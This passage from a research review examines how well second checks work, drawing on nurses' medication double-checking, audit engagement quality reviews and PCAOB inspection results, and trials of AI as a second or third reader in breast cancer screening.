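Nurses often describe practical obstacles to careful second checks. For *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues (2024) spent 230 hours observing three English children's wards and interviewed staff. The nurses' explanations for cursory second checks included staffing, lack of time, familiar medicines and the rules about signing. Some wards hardly had room for two people to work. In one medicine room, a computer on a trolley took up one person's space, so two nurses preparing medicines were crowded. Phone calls, alarms and questions from parents also interrupted nurses.

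Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, found similar obstacles in a review of 14 studies, including heavy workloads and difficulty finding a second nurse. They also describe nurses who deliberately skipped the check in low-risk situations, or when they trusted their own and their colleagues' accuracy. Others may treat the check as routine and stop paying attention, assume their colleague is taking responsibility, or hesitate to question a senior nurse.

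Westbrook estimates that a second check takes roughly six to nine minutes, and the nurses in the simulation overwhelmingly said that independent checks were not feasible on a busy ward. If a manager responds to poor checks only by requiring more signatures, staff may therefore sign without doing any more checking. The same could happen with AI outputs if an employer requires two approvals but gives the second reviewer no extra time.

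#### Does the wider evidence support double-checking?

The evidence is thin. In their review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020) found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors or less harm than single-checking. Only three of the studies they reviewed reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. Zhao and colleagues explain that the review identified only three good-quality studies. One found significantly fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule.

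Controlled experiments are somewhat more favourable to double checking. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues, 2018) found that two nurses detected more errors than one in a simulated case, but still missed many. In some pairs, the first nurse voiced a concern and the second wrongly reassured them. A second reviewer can therefore do harm by talking a colleague out of a correct suspicion, a risk that the simple model of two separate checks leaves out.

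One US children's intensive care unit stopped requiring double-checks for high-risk medicines. Westbrook reports that Konwinski and colleagues followed 4,417 children over 40 months and found no increase in errors, deaths or length of stay. A study of this size might miss a small rise in serious harm. Westbrook campaigns for hospitals to drop mandatory double-checks and let nurses decide when they need one. The ward evidence supports doubts about the checks that nurses currently perform, but it is much weaker evidence about independent checks by experienced nurses, who did considerably better in pairs in Westbrook's own trial.

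### Independent or collaborative checking?

*Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025) found that participants who checked independently identified trains on the wrong route more accurately than those who checked collaboratively. The 198 participants worked in pairs during a 32-minute simulation. The result is relevant to organisations that might let two reviewers work through a case together because independent checks are hard to arrange.

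Participants were also more accurate when they only had to match pieces of information than when they had to analyse and combine them. Interruptions were not measurably linked to performance, although nurses often blame them for errors. A short simulation may not reproduce the interruptions of a hospital shift, where a nurse might return to a half-prepared dose after dealing with an emergency.

Everyone in the rail experiment worked in pairs, so it compares two kinds of double-checking and cannot show how much either improves on a person working alone. It also doesn't show why collaboration did worse. Participants might have accepted a partner's suggestion, left the work to the partner, or spent time talking that an independent checker would have spent looking at trains.

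### Motivation, saving effort or priming?

Reviewers may make less effort because nobody will notice their individual contribution, or because they reasonably judge that another search would add little. Or they may anchor on the first result, however hard they work. In most of the studies above, at least two of these explanations could account for the results.

Low motivation should reduce effort even when reviewers cannot see the first result, as long as nobody can tell who did the work. The plant simulations fit this explanation, and so does the recovery when participants expected individual feedback. The blinded sequences do not, because people kept up their effort even though partners were also duplicating each other's work. Knowing that someone else will check evidently does not always make people try less hard.

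We would expect a reviewer who wants to save effort to adjust to how good the other reviewer is. Second checkers of documents and chemicals did check less when the first checker was highly reliable, and other studies have found that people sometimes work harder to make up for a partner who performs poorly. Reviewers may also cut back consciously. In the unblinded mammogram experiment, second inspectors gave an average rating of 5.2 out of 7 to the statement that they had worked as hard as they would have alone, compared with 6.1 for first inspectors, a difference just short of statistical significance. Cymek takes this as a sign of a deliberate strategy or a "quick-check mentality".

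In the 2022 experiment, second checkers who cut back on quality control did not put more effort into the task for which they alone were responsible. An easier second review may therefore not lead reviewers to give more attention to their other work, as an employer might expect.

When reviewers make less effort because someone else also checks, it is hard even in principle to tell whether they are less motivated or sensibly saving effort. Cymek and colleagues draw on Karau and Williams's theory that people put effort into a shared task only as far as they expect it to lead to something they value. Individual feedback makes a reviewer's own work count for more, so it could restore effort under either explanation. A better test would vary the first reviewer's reliability while keeping the feedback the same.

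Priming can occur without any loss of effort. In the simulated mammogram task, second inspectors who followed a scripted partner that never marked a harmless spot raised 0.4 false alarms on average, compared with 1.6 for people working alone. They may have become more reluctant to mark anything, which would not be visible from search time alone. Similarly, people who inspected circuit boards after a robot still searched almost the whole surface, but they found fewer of the defects the robot had missed than people working alone did. Inattention could also explain that result.

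On a hospital ward, a nurse who hears a colleague say "this should be 5 milligrams" may be primed to read an ambiguous label as 5, and may also see little reason to repeat the calculation. The observational study recorded that the first nurse shared this information with the second, but not how carefully the second nurse checked, so it cannot separate priming from reduced effort.

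## What does audit review add when reviewers differ in rank, expertise and interests?

Two radiologists reading a mammogram do the same job, and two nurses checking a dose do roughly the same job, but the people who review an audit have different jobs and ranks. They notice different kinds of error and may depend on one another for future work. Audits therefore provide evidence on whether reviewers with different expertise catch more errors together, and whether their working relationships make them lenient.

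Suppose a retailer reports $50 million of unsold stock. A junior auditor visits a warehouse, counts a sample of boxes and records the test and its conclusion in a workpaper. A senior auditor checks the arithmetic and whether the test supports the conclusion. A manager considers whether the team visited the right warehouses and whether some of the stock is too old to sell at full price. The engagement partner, who is responsible for the whole audit, decides whether to accept the $50 million figure. The engagement quality reviewer then asks the partner how the team reached that decision and reads some of the workpapers behind it.

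Only the junior auditor saw the boxes. If some were empty and the junior auditor opened none of them, four more people could read the file carefully without finding out.

### What must an engagement quality reviewer do?

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its *AS 1220* requires an engagement quality review for every audit under PCAOB standards. The firm that issues the audit report can appoint a reviewer from inside or outside the firm, but an inside reviewer must be a partner or hold an equivalent position. The reviewer must know enough to lead the audit and, except at some small firms, can't have led either of the previous two audits.

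The reviewer evaluates the team's significant judgements by talking to the partner and other team members and reading documents. These judgements include how large an error must be to matter, where the risk of fraud lies, and what to do about the errors the team found. The reviewer also reads the financial statements and the draft audit report. The firm can't release the report until the reviewer approves it.

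The standard does not require the reviewer to repeat the team's tests. The reviewer may approve the report if, after a careful review, they are "not aware of a significant engagement deficiency", such as missing evidence or a wrong conclusion. This approval gives weaker assurance than a second radiologist's conclusion that a scan is normal.

US audits outside the PCAOB's rules, such as those of most private companies, follow *SQMS 2*, a standard from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. The international equivalent, *International Standard on Quality Management (ISQM) 2*, has the same structure and also centres on significant judgements and selected documents. According to *How to prevent late-stage engagement quality review surprises*, a Journal of Accountancy guide to the AICPA standard in practice, reviewing individual workpapers in detail is not the engagement quality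 reviewer's job.

The guide describes two real audits that show what such a reviewer can catch. In one, a retailer had bought a smaller chain during the year. The team calculated the cash flow from operations using the full yearly changes in stock, customer debts and supplier bills, although part of each change came from the purchase and belonged under investing. The reviewer objected, and the team corrected the statement just before the deadline.

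In the other, a manufacturer was having its first full audit after years of more limited checks. The reviewer noticed that the team had never tested the stock and customer debts at the start of the year. By then nobody could count the opening stock, so the audit firm could give an opinion on the closing balance sheet but not on the year's income or cash flows.

An experienced accountant could spot both problems without leaving the office, because the accounts or the file showed that something was wrong or missing.

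The second case also shows a drawback of reviewing late. An objection a few days before the deadline can damage the firm's relationship with its client, which pressures the reviewer to approve. But a reviewer who advises the team from the start may end up evaluating their own advice. The AICPA standard lists this "self-review" threat to objectivity, along with familiarity, self-interest and intimidation. In *Engagement Quality Review*, a review of how AS 1220 has worked, PCAOB staff found that reviewers working under that standard had become involved earlier in audits.

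### Do seniors and managers catch different errors?

Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002), in *Error Detection by Industry‐Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review*, tested whether seniors and managers complement each other as reviewers. They distinguished mechanical errors, such as a wrong total, from conceptual ones, such as relying on a test that can't support the conclusion. Seniors and managers first worked individually, and the researchers combined their results on paper into "nominal teams", which they compared with real teams. They also compared auditors working within their industry specialism with auditors working outside it.

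Within their specialism, seniors found more of the mechanical errors and managers found more of the conceptual ones. Beyer, Draeger and Rapley (2020), in *Audit Engagement Review*, cite a 1994 study by Ramsay that also found that the two ranks were better at detecting different types of error.

Reviewers in experiments like these have rarely found more than half of the planted errors, so a second reviewer has plenty left to find. An invented example shows how much the mix of reviewers could matter. Suppose a senior misses 30% of mechanical errors and 70% of conceptual ones, a manager misses 70% of mechanical errors and 30% of conceptual ones, and the two types are equally common. Each reviewer then misses half of all errors. If reviewers' misses within each type are independent, pairs of reviewers perform as follows.

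| Pair | Mechanical errors missed | Conceptual errors missed | All errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two seniors | 9% | 49% | 29% |
| Two managers | 49% | 9% | 29% |
| One senior and one manager | 21% | 21% | 21% |

The mixed pair does better than the 25% that independent misses would give overall, and pairs of the same rank do worse.

Real teams did not achieve all of this potential gain. Even within their specialism, they found fewer mechanical errors than the nominal teams, although they found about as many conceptual ones. Managers who know that a senior has already checked the details may skip the arithmetic but still consider the conceptual questions their own responsibility. That would be a sensible way to save effort if the senior's check is good. Owhoso and colleagues' results do not establish whether this happened, but they show that combining the errors found by people who worked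 separately can overstate how many a real chain will catch.

Outside their industry specialism, neither rank was effective at detecting errors, and real teams did worse than nominal teams on both types of error. Having a senior manager approve AI-drafted work in an unfamiliar field may therefore add less than the manager's rank suggests.

NC State describes a study of 2,047 listed companies audited between 2003 and 2015, which found that audit offices' expertise carried over from one industry to another. This doesn't contradict the experiment, because the researchers deliberately chose a task that is much the same in every industry. Someone who has learned to check one company's tax calculation can probably check another's, but knowing how a bank values its loans is of little help in checking the value of a farmer's cattle.

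In *Do Audit Teams Affect Audit Production and Quality?*, Cahan, Che and colleagues (2023) used one large firm's records of the hours each team member worked. Teams with more industry knowledge on average put in more audit effort. This may be because knowledgeable auditors see more that needs checking, but more hours do not necessarily lead to fewer mistakes.

#### Should each rank look for only one kind of error?

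If seniors are better at finding mechanical errors and managers at finding conceptual ones, a firm might tell each rank to look only for the kind it is better at finding. According to *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review*, the auditing literature recommends this, but surveys suggest that both ranks commonly look for both kinds.

When reviewers divide the work by error type, nobody backs up the person responsible for each type. In the invented example, the senior would miss 30% of mechanical errors and the manager 30% of conceptual ones, so 30% of all errors would get through instead of 21%. Dividing the work would catch more errors only if concentrating on one type cut each reviewer's miss rate for that type from 30% to below 21%. It could still be worthwhile at a somewhat higher miss rate if it saved a lot of time.

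Reviewers also need practice in the work they review. In Carrasco's (2016) experiment, staff auditors who had prepared basic audit work before reviewing someone else's found more of the planted mechanical errors than those who had only reviewed. The staff also performed better when a high-ranking auditor was physically present. If an AI takes over the preparation, junior reviewers may lose the experience that helps them catch its mistakes.

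### Are reviewers lenient towards colleagues?

An engagement quality reviewer often works at the same firm as the partner under review. The two may share an office, have lunch together, or review each other's audits. The reviewer might accept a decision that a stranger would challenge, just to avoid an argument.

*Are Engagement Quality Reviews Really Objective?* (Jones, Strand Norman and Rose, 2011) tested this in an experiment on a contingent liability, a possible cost that depends on a future event, such as the outcome of a lawsuit. A company may have to disclose such a cost in the notes to its accounts or, if the loss is likely enough, recognise it as a liability. The engagement partner had made a decision that suited the client's management, who opposed disclosure. Participants reviewed that decision either as members of the partner's own office, with administrative, economic or social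 ties to the partner, or as members of the firm's national office, without such ties.

Both groups challenged the partner and recommended disclosure, but they agreed with the partner on whether to recognise the liability in the accounts. When the loss was unlikely, reviewers from the national office were less likely than local ones to insist on disclosure, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. This doesn't necessarily mean the national reviewers were lenient, since companies don't have to disclose every remote possibility.

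The experiment is reassuring, but it used a hypothetical case. Participants had nothing to lose by disagreeing with an imaginary partner, whereas a real reviewer might have to work with that partner for years. The result shows that knowing about a tie does not automatically make reviewers easier to sway, but it is much weaker evidence about what they do when a colleague's bonus or a large client is at stake.

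In a survey, 127 audit partners with experience as engagement quality reviewers each recalled a review in which they had discussed or negotiated an issue with the engagement partner. They described the process as professional, collegial and non-adversarial, and aimed mainly at resolving difficult accounting questions. Sometimes the reviewer's suggestion prevailed and sometimes the engagement partner's, but frequently the two arrived at a new solution.

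Discussion can produce a new solution, which is an advantage over a second radiologist's vote. But the partners in the survey chose which review to describe, and only reviews in which an issue came up qualified. The survey therefore can't show how often reviewers kept quiet to preserve a good relationship or failed to notice a problem. Reviewers may also remember their conduct as more principled than it was.

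#### Does the reviewer's view of the preparer matter?

Reviewers further down the hierarchy do treat preparers differently. *Coaching Today's Auditors* reports an experiment in which 132 audit seniors reviewed a workpaper containing planted errors. The workpaper covered unrecorded liabilities, which are bills a company owes but has left out of its accounts. The researchers varied whether the preparer worked in the senior's own office or abroad, and whether the preparer was likely to return to the same audit the next year.

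Seniors identified more with preparers from their own office, and gave more coaching to those they identified with, for example by asking probing questions instead of just requesting a correction. They also gave more coaching to preparers they expected to work with again, wherever those preparers were based.

Seniors who coached more also found more of the planted errors. The researchers did not assign anyone to coach, so this doesn't show that asking reviewers to coach makes them more accurate. Conscientious seniors may do more of both, and those who coached more also spent longer on the review. Still, the results suggest that caring about the preparer's development doesn't have to make reviewers check less well. Reviewers would mostly lose this motive if the preparer were an AI that could not learn from their comments.

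Reviewers may also trust their team too much. Compliance Week describes an online experiment in which Michele Frank and Vicky Hoffman asked nearly 120 managers and senior managers from the four largest accounting firms whether they agreed with a team's decision about a $1.2 million reduction in the value of a client's stock. The researchers concluded that reviewers may sometimes give the team the benefit of the doubt even when they are trying not to. As with the dermatopathologists who denied that an earlier diagnosis influenced them, a reviewer's intention to be objective does not guarantee an objective review.

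### What if the file gives a misleading picture?

Reviewers depend on what the preparer chose to write down. A preparer who knows that the partner hopes to accept a client's estimate can describe the supporting evidence at length and mention the doubts in one line. Even if every sentence is true, the reviewer may come away more confident than the evidence warrants. Hiding the preparer's conclusion would not solve this, because the preparer also selected the evidence.

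The preparer may also have started from someone else's work. Auditors often begin with workpapers prepopulated with last year's assessments. *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy* describes an experiment with audit staff that replicated earlier findings that these defaults make risk assessments less accurate. Regulators worry that auditors miss changes in a client's risks. A reviewer who compares this year's workpaper with last year's may find the similarity reassuring.

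Many auditors now also use data analytic tests, programs that search a client's records for suspicious patterns, and pass them on to their successors when they change jobs. NC State (2025) summarises an experiment by Li, Gold, Brazel and Leiby in which such a test produced a warning sign of fraud. The researchers suspected that auditors who had inherited the test would feel less ownership of it and so be less sceptical than those who had developed it. The experiment had 173 participants, and Brazel called the difference in performance "fairly dramatic", according to AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*.

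In that experiment, the tool worked and its warning was visible. The problem was how people responded to a warning from a test that someone else had built. An employee who receives alerts from an AI reviewer that another department chose and configured is in a similar position.

### Can typing errors reveal a weak review?

Outsiders can rarely see how well anyone reviewed an audit. They also can't count the errors that everyone missed, because most undetected misstatements are never discovered. Unlike a missed cancer, a misstatement may have no visible consequences, and the company has little reason to look for it. Real audits therefore provide much weaker evidence than screening does about how accurate reviewers are.

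Beyer and colleagues looked for indirect signs of careless auditing in the audit report. This short document is the main thing an auditor publishes, and several people read it before it goes out, from junior staff to the engagement quality reviewer. Partners told the researchers that they review it at least as carefully as the rest of the audit, so any mistakes left in it may mean the team was careless elsewhere too.

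The researchers examined 1,875 reports on 1,148 US companies for financial years ending between December 2017 and December 2018. A new format had just come into force, so auditors couldn't simply copy the previous year's text. Major errors included leaving out wording that the PCAOB requires. Minor ones were mostly slips, such as writing "our audits includes" or leaving the word "draft" in the final version.

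Both kinds of error were more likely when auditors finished close to the filing deadline, and minor errors were less common when clients paid higher fees. Reports by the largest firms, or on companies in industries prone to lawsuits, were not significantly less likely to contain errors, although the researchers had expected the greater risk to make auditors more careful.

More importantly, companies whose audit reports contained errors were more likely to correct their accounts later through an out-of-period adjustment, meaning they put the correction in the current year's figures instead of reissuing the old accounts. Companies use these adjustments for errors they consider too small to require reissued accounts, but the largest one in 2019, at Xerox, reduced net income by $110 million.

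Errors in audit reports did not predict restatements or revisions, the more serious corrections, in which a company changes its published accounts. Perhaps careless review lets through only small misstatements. Serious corrections may also be too rare to show a pattern in a sample of this size, and managers have reasons to prefer less conspicuous corrections. Beyer and colleagues also found that a partner's error rate predicted out-of-period adjustments at that partner's other clients, which makes it less likely that a few chaotic companies explain the whole result.

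The link with deadlines doesn't prove that time pressure caused the errors. A client with messy records could both delay the audit and make mistakes more likely. A good reviewer might also overlook a typing error while concentrating on a $200 million estimate. Typing errors are probably useful for comparing many audits, but a single one is weak evidence of how well the team checked the accounts.

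### What do inspectors find?

PCAOB inspectors reopen the files of selected audits and look for serious shortcomings. When they find that a team lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion, every layer has failed to stop the problem, including the engagement quality reviewer. But if a reviewer catches the problem first, the team can fix it before publishing the report, and it won't appear in the inspectors' findings.

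The deficiency rate therefore can't show how much the review added. Suppose teams at one firm make a serious error on 50 of 100 audits and its reviewers catch 40 of them, while teams at another firm make a serious error on 10 of 100 and its reviewers catch none. Both firms end up with 10 deficient audits, although review helped only at the first.

The PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Engagement Quality Reviews* (2023) reports that the share of inspected firms with at least one deficiency in these reviews rose from 37% in 2020 to 42% in 2022. The changing mix of inspected firms does not explain the rise. If each category of firm had kept its 2020 rate, the 2022 mix would have lowered the overall rate to about 34%.

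Some of the large changes within categories involve only a few firms. The deficiency rate for US firms in global networks rose by 33 percentage points in one year because three of the six firms had a deficiency, up from one. The PCAOB also does not choose audits to be representative, so these figures don't give the rate for all audits.

Of the notices that inspectors issued about these reviews in 2021 and 2022, 82% were for a reviewer's failure to identify a deficiency that the inspectors later found. Only 5% were for audits with no review at all, and 6% were for reviewers who lacked the necessary competence or objectivity. However, inspectors typically start from a fault in the audit and then ask whether the reviewer should have caught it, which may make the fault look more obvious than it was at the time.

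#### Enforcement cases

The PCAOB has punished firms and reviewers in more extreme cases. In the PCAOB's summary of actions from October 2022 to June 2023:

- One firm issued reports on the same client for three years without any engagement quality review.
- Another failed to document the reviewer's approval on nine audits. On two of them, the reviewer had carried out some of the audit work, and so was no longer an objective outsider.
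- One reviewer approved several reports without properly evaluating how the teams had handled significant risks, including the risk of fraud in unusual transactions.
- One firm had no adequate policies to keep partners' workloads manageable enough for them to review competently.

In July 2025, the PCAOB sanctioned the firm Michael Coglianese, CPA P.C., for failures in engagement quality reviews on 17 engagements. Cases like these show that a required review can exist only on paper, but not how often that happens. The amount of enforcement also depends on the regulator's priorities. Penalties in PCAOB auditing cases fell by half in 2025, to $17.6 million, but remained above the average for the previous five years, according to JD Supra's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026).

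Better evidence would come from comparing audits with and without a review. PCAOB staff attempted something similar by comparing audits before and after AS 1220 took effect. They found some evidence that audits improved, but warned that this did not show the standard caused the improvement. Reviewers spent more time on their reviews afterwards, but the increase was so small compared with the total hours in an audit that even a modest improvement could justify it.

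#### Did audits suddenly improve in 2025?

In August 2026 the PCAOB published the results of its 2025 inspections. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had not obtained enough evidence.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
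| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The combined rate for the first four firms (the Big Four) fell from 20% to 8% in a year. EY attributed its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and talent. The PCAOB picks most of the audits it inspects because they look risky, so the rate among all audits may well be lower.

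George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that audits improved enough to explain the fall in the Big Four's rate from 20% to 8%. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he calculates that the rate would have fallen only to between 14% and 17% if earlier trends had continued. He used the AI model Claude to calculate the odds that the fall was due to chance, checked the calculation himself, and got 1 in 14,000.

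Kramer suspects that the regulator has become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Firms can challenge findings before publication, and the four reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. Kramer thinks the board may have removed some findings at the firms' request. He concedes that this is speculation, because the process is confidential, but thinks it is even more speculative to attribute the whole fall to four firms improving at the same time.

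The longer record partly supports his doubts about the measure, if not his explanation. The Big Four's deficiency rate was 12% in 2020 and 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). Changes in audit quality alone seem unlikely to explain such a large rise in two years and a more than full recovery by 2025. Some of the movement probably comes from which audits the inspectors chose and how strictly they judged them.

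The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, calls the latest results a sign of meaningful progress in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), but cautions that inspections do not comprehensively assess a firm. Internationally, a 2025 survey of regulators from 52 jurisdictions found an increase in inspection problems, although the longer-term trend has generally been downward, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

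Even if US audits improved as much as the inspections suggest, we can't tell from the inspection results which layer of review was responsible. Junior auditors may have made fewer mistakes, managers may have caught more of them, or engagement quality reviewers may have objected more often. To tell these apart, a firm would have to record what each reviewer found and changed before the report went out, as English screening centres do when they store both readers' decisions.

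## What happens when an AI is one of two independent readers?

Warren and colleagues tested an AI as second reader on the past screening records of 50,000 women from two London centres. They paired the first reader's original decision with that of a Google AI, which read the images without access to the first reader's decision.

Most earlier studies of this kind had no real arbitrators. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), a review of 13 studies, reports that when the AI flagged a woman whom both original readers had cleared, there was no arbitration on record, so researchers often used the second reader's all-clear instead. Under that rule, a cancer that only the AI had flagged could never count as detected.

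Warren and colleagues instead had 22 qualified readers arbitrate in pairs, following each centre's own rules. In each of the 8,732 arbitrations, the pair looked at the current mammogram and any earlier one, and then at the two opinions. An AI opinion was a set of boxes around suspicious areas, with no score for how suspicious they were. The researchers then compared the decisions with every cancer diagnosed within 39 months.

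After arbitration, the AI and one human reader had a sensitivity of 49.2% and a specificity of 96.8%, compared with 48.0% and 96.5% for two human readers. The researchers set out to show that the AI arrangement was "non-inferior", meaning no more than five percentage points worse on either measure. That margin is generous, since a five-point loss of specificity would more than double the false alarms. But the results were well within it. The confidence interval excludes a loss of more than 0.7 points in sensitivity, or about five of the 723 cancers.

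| | Centre 1, two humans | Centre 1, human and AI | Centre 2, two humans | Centre 2, human and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human screen readings | 46,038 | 23,019 | 45,166 | 22,583 |
| Arbitrations | 891 | 2,158 | 2,558 | 3,125 |
| Women recalled | 4.3% | 3.7% | 4.1% | 4.2% |

Arbitrations rose by 142% at the first centre, which arbitrated only disagreements, and by 22% at the second, which already arbitrated every flag. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. Applying that assumption directly to the counts in the table gives a smaller saving, about a third at each centre. The AI could not process 8.7% of the women's mammograms, such as those showing implants, and these would still need two human readers.

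Some of the extra disagreements may reflect the AI's independence. The companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), reports that human second readers at both centres could see the first verdict. But blinding is unlikely to explain most of the increase. In the English records that Quinn and colleagues analysed, blinded human readers disagreed on 3.6% of women, while the AI arrangement sent 9.4% of women to arbitration at the first centre. The AI mostly flagged women whom a second person would have passed.

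### What happened to the AI's extra catches?

Many of the women whom only the AI flagged had cancer. The table shows what happened to the cancers in arbitration, using counts calculated from the percentages Warren and colleagues report. "Before" means at least one of the two readers flagged the woman.

| Cancers | Total | Two humans, before | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after |
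|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screen | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval cancers | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Found at the next screening round | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| All | 723 | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

With the AI as second reader, the pair flagged 32.4% of the later interval cancers and 34.0% of the cancers found at the next round, more than twice the human pair's share. After arbitration, 8.8% and 8.1% were still flagged. The AI arrangement's lead over two humans shrank from 70 cancers to 9, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

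The first row of the table slightly favours the human readers, because a cancer counted as found at the original screen only if the centre had recalled the woman, which means at least one human reader had flagged each one. The study's arbitrators still dismissed 26 of these 352 cancers when given two human readers' opinions. Evidently, two panels of arbitrators can reach different decisions about the same woman, with or without an AI.

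Recalling a woman who was later diagnosed with cancer would not always have led to an earlier diagnosis either. The assessment clinic would still have had to find the tumour up to three years before it was diagnosed, when it might have been tiny or not yet there. The "before" figures are therefore an upper limit on what the AI could have contributed.

### Did the arbitrators distrust the AI too much?

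The arbitrators overruled 93 correct flags by the AI. Of these, 13 were for cancers found at the original screen, 28 for interval cancers and 52 for cancers found at the next round. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026), an account by two members of the Google team, describes these decisions as mistakes and calls for work to build experts' trust and make the AI's results easier to explain.

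Some evidence supports that view. In a survey after the study, 15 of 21 arbitrators said they "somewhat trusted" the AI's information, the second-lowest of five options, and one did not trust it at all. Expert radiologists had recorded the true location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women. In 24 of these cases, the AI had marked only the cancer, and the arbitrators still dismissed it. In another 20, the AI had marked the cancer and at least one harmless spot. Four women had more than one cancer, and the AI had marked only one of them.

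In the remaining 36 cases, the AI correctly flagged a woman with cancer but marked the wrong place. An arbitrator who examined the marked area would have seen harmless tissue and had good reason to dismiss the flag. If the woman had been recalled anyway, the clinic might still have found the cancer, but it would have started by looking in the wrong place.

An AI often marks the wrong location when it flags a cancer this early. Kelly and colleagues found that when the same AI flagged a mammogram that preceded an interval cancer, it marked the exact site 58% of the time. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* covers 46 interval cancers from three-dimensional screening and reports 16 correct locations and 11 incorrect ones. A study that counts only whether the AI flagged the right woman will therefore overstate how much the AI's flags can help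 a person who has to check them.

The arbitrators also correctly overruled the AI on 2,307 women without cancer, so about 96% of their decisions to overrule it were right. If the centres had accepted every flag the arbitrators overruled, they would have recalled the 93 women with cancer, but also about 25 women without cancer for each of them. Under the AI arrangement as tested, they recalled about four women without cancer for each woman with it. Arbitration raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%, cutting false alarms from about 5,300 to about 1,400.

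Earlier mammograms seem to have influenced many of these decisions. About 75% of the 93 women had one, compared with about half of all women whose cases went to arbitration under the AI arrangement. A spot that has not changed in three years is usually harmless, but a slow-growing cancer can look much the same. The AI did not analyse earlier images, so the arbitrators had useful information that it lacked, but it sometimes misled them.

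Warren and colleagues' results cannot show how much distrust contributed, because the arbitrators always knew which marks came from the AI. A better test would give arbitrators the same marks but tell some of them that a colleague had made them.

The Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD comes closer to separating the two explanations. Two radiologists and an AI independently read the mammograms of nearly 55,000 women, and a panel discussed every woman any of them flagged. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports how often the panel recalled women that only one of the three flagged.

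| Flagged only by | Recalled by the panel | Recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| The AI | 4.6% | 22% |

Every 1,000 flags from the AI alone led to about 10 diagnosed cancers, compared with about 5 for every 1,000 from a lone radiologist. Yet the panel recalled three times as many women when only a radiologist had flagged them. This suggests that the panel demanded stronger evidence before acting on an AI's flag. But the AI may also have raised many obviously false flags and a few obviously correct ones, in which case a fair panel would have produced similar figures. The researchers also suggest that the AI may flag signs that are less obvious to people. They planned to count the interval cancers among the dismissed cases, which would help settle the question.

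### Does an AI make different mistakes from a human reader?

Kelly and colleagues compared the AI with human readers on the records of 115,973 women at five UK services, including the two London centres. On its own, the AI had a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% compared with 95.2%.

A second reader's value depends on how many of the first reader's misses it catches. The first readers cleared about 1,130 of the 2,001 women who had cancer or later developed it. Kelly and colleagues' detection rates imply that the AI flagged roughly 310 of these missed women, or about a quarter, while the human second readers flagged only 110 to 135, or about a tenth.

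The AI's errors were less dependent on the first reader's than the human second readers' errors were, but the comparison is not entirely fair. At four of the five services, the human second readers could see the first verdict. The AI also flagged more women than the first readers did (6.5% compared with 5.5%), and some of its correct flags pointed to the wrong place.

Kelly and colleagues also simulated replacing the second reader with an AI. Human screen readings fell by 46%, arbitration readings rose by 60%, and total reading time fell by 32%. Flagged cancers rose by about 18%, but this was before arbitration. In Warren and colleagues' study, the equivalent gain was 17% before arbitration and under 3% afterwards. An organisation that tests an AI reviewer by counting the faults it flags could similarly overestimate its value, because a flagged fault matters only if somebody acts on it.

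In the simulation, two human readers flagged 40 cancers that the first reader and the AI missed, while the first reader and the AI flagged 231 that the two humans missed. Most cancers in both groups were of higher-risk types.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), a German study, gives a less favourable picture of the cancers that only an AI finds. It added a different AI to the two radiologists who read each of 15,356 women's mammograms. The radiologists did not know the AI's result until the consensus meeting. The AI alone flagged 10 of the 115 cancers found, and the nine invasive ones among them were all of a type that tends to grow slowly. The AI missed 13 cancers that a radiologist had flagged, four of them triple-negative, an aggressive type. These numbers are too small to show that AI readers generally find milder cancers.

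### Adding an AI check after two people

An organisation can also keep both human reviewers and use the AI to look for anything they missed. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports GEMINI, a study that tested this with 10,889 women during routine screening in north-east Scotland. Two people read each woman's mammograms as usual, with arbitration where they disagreed. The AI's verdict was used only after that. If it had flagged a woman who had not been recalled, two or three senior readers looked at her images again with the AI's marks visible.

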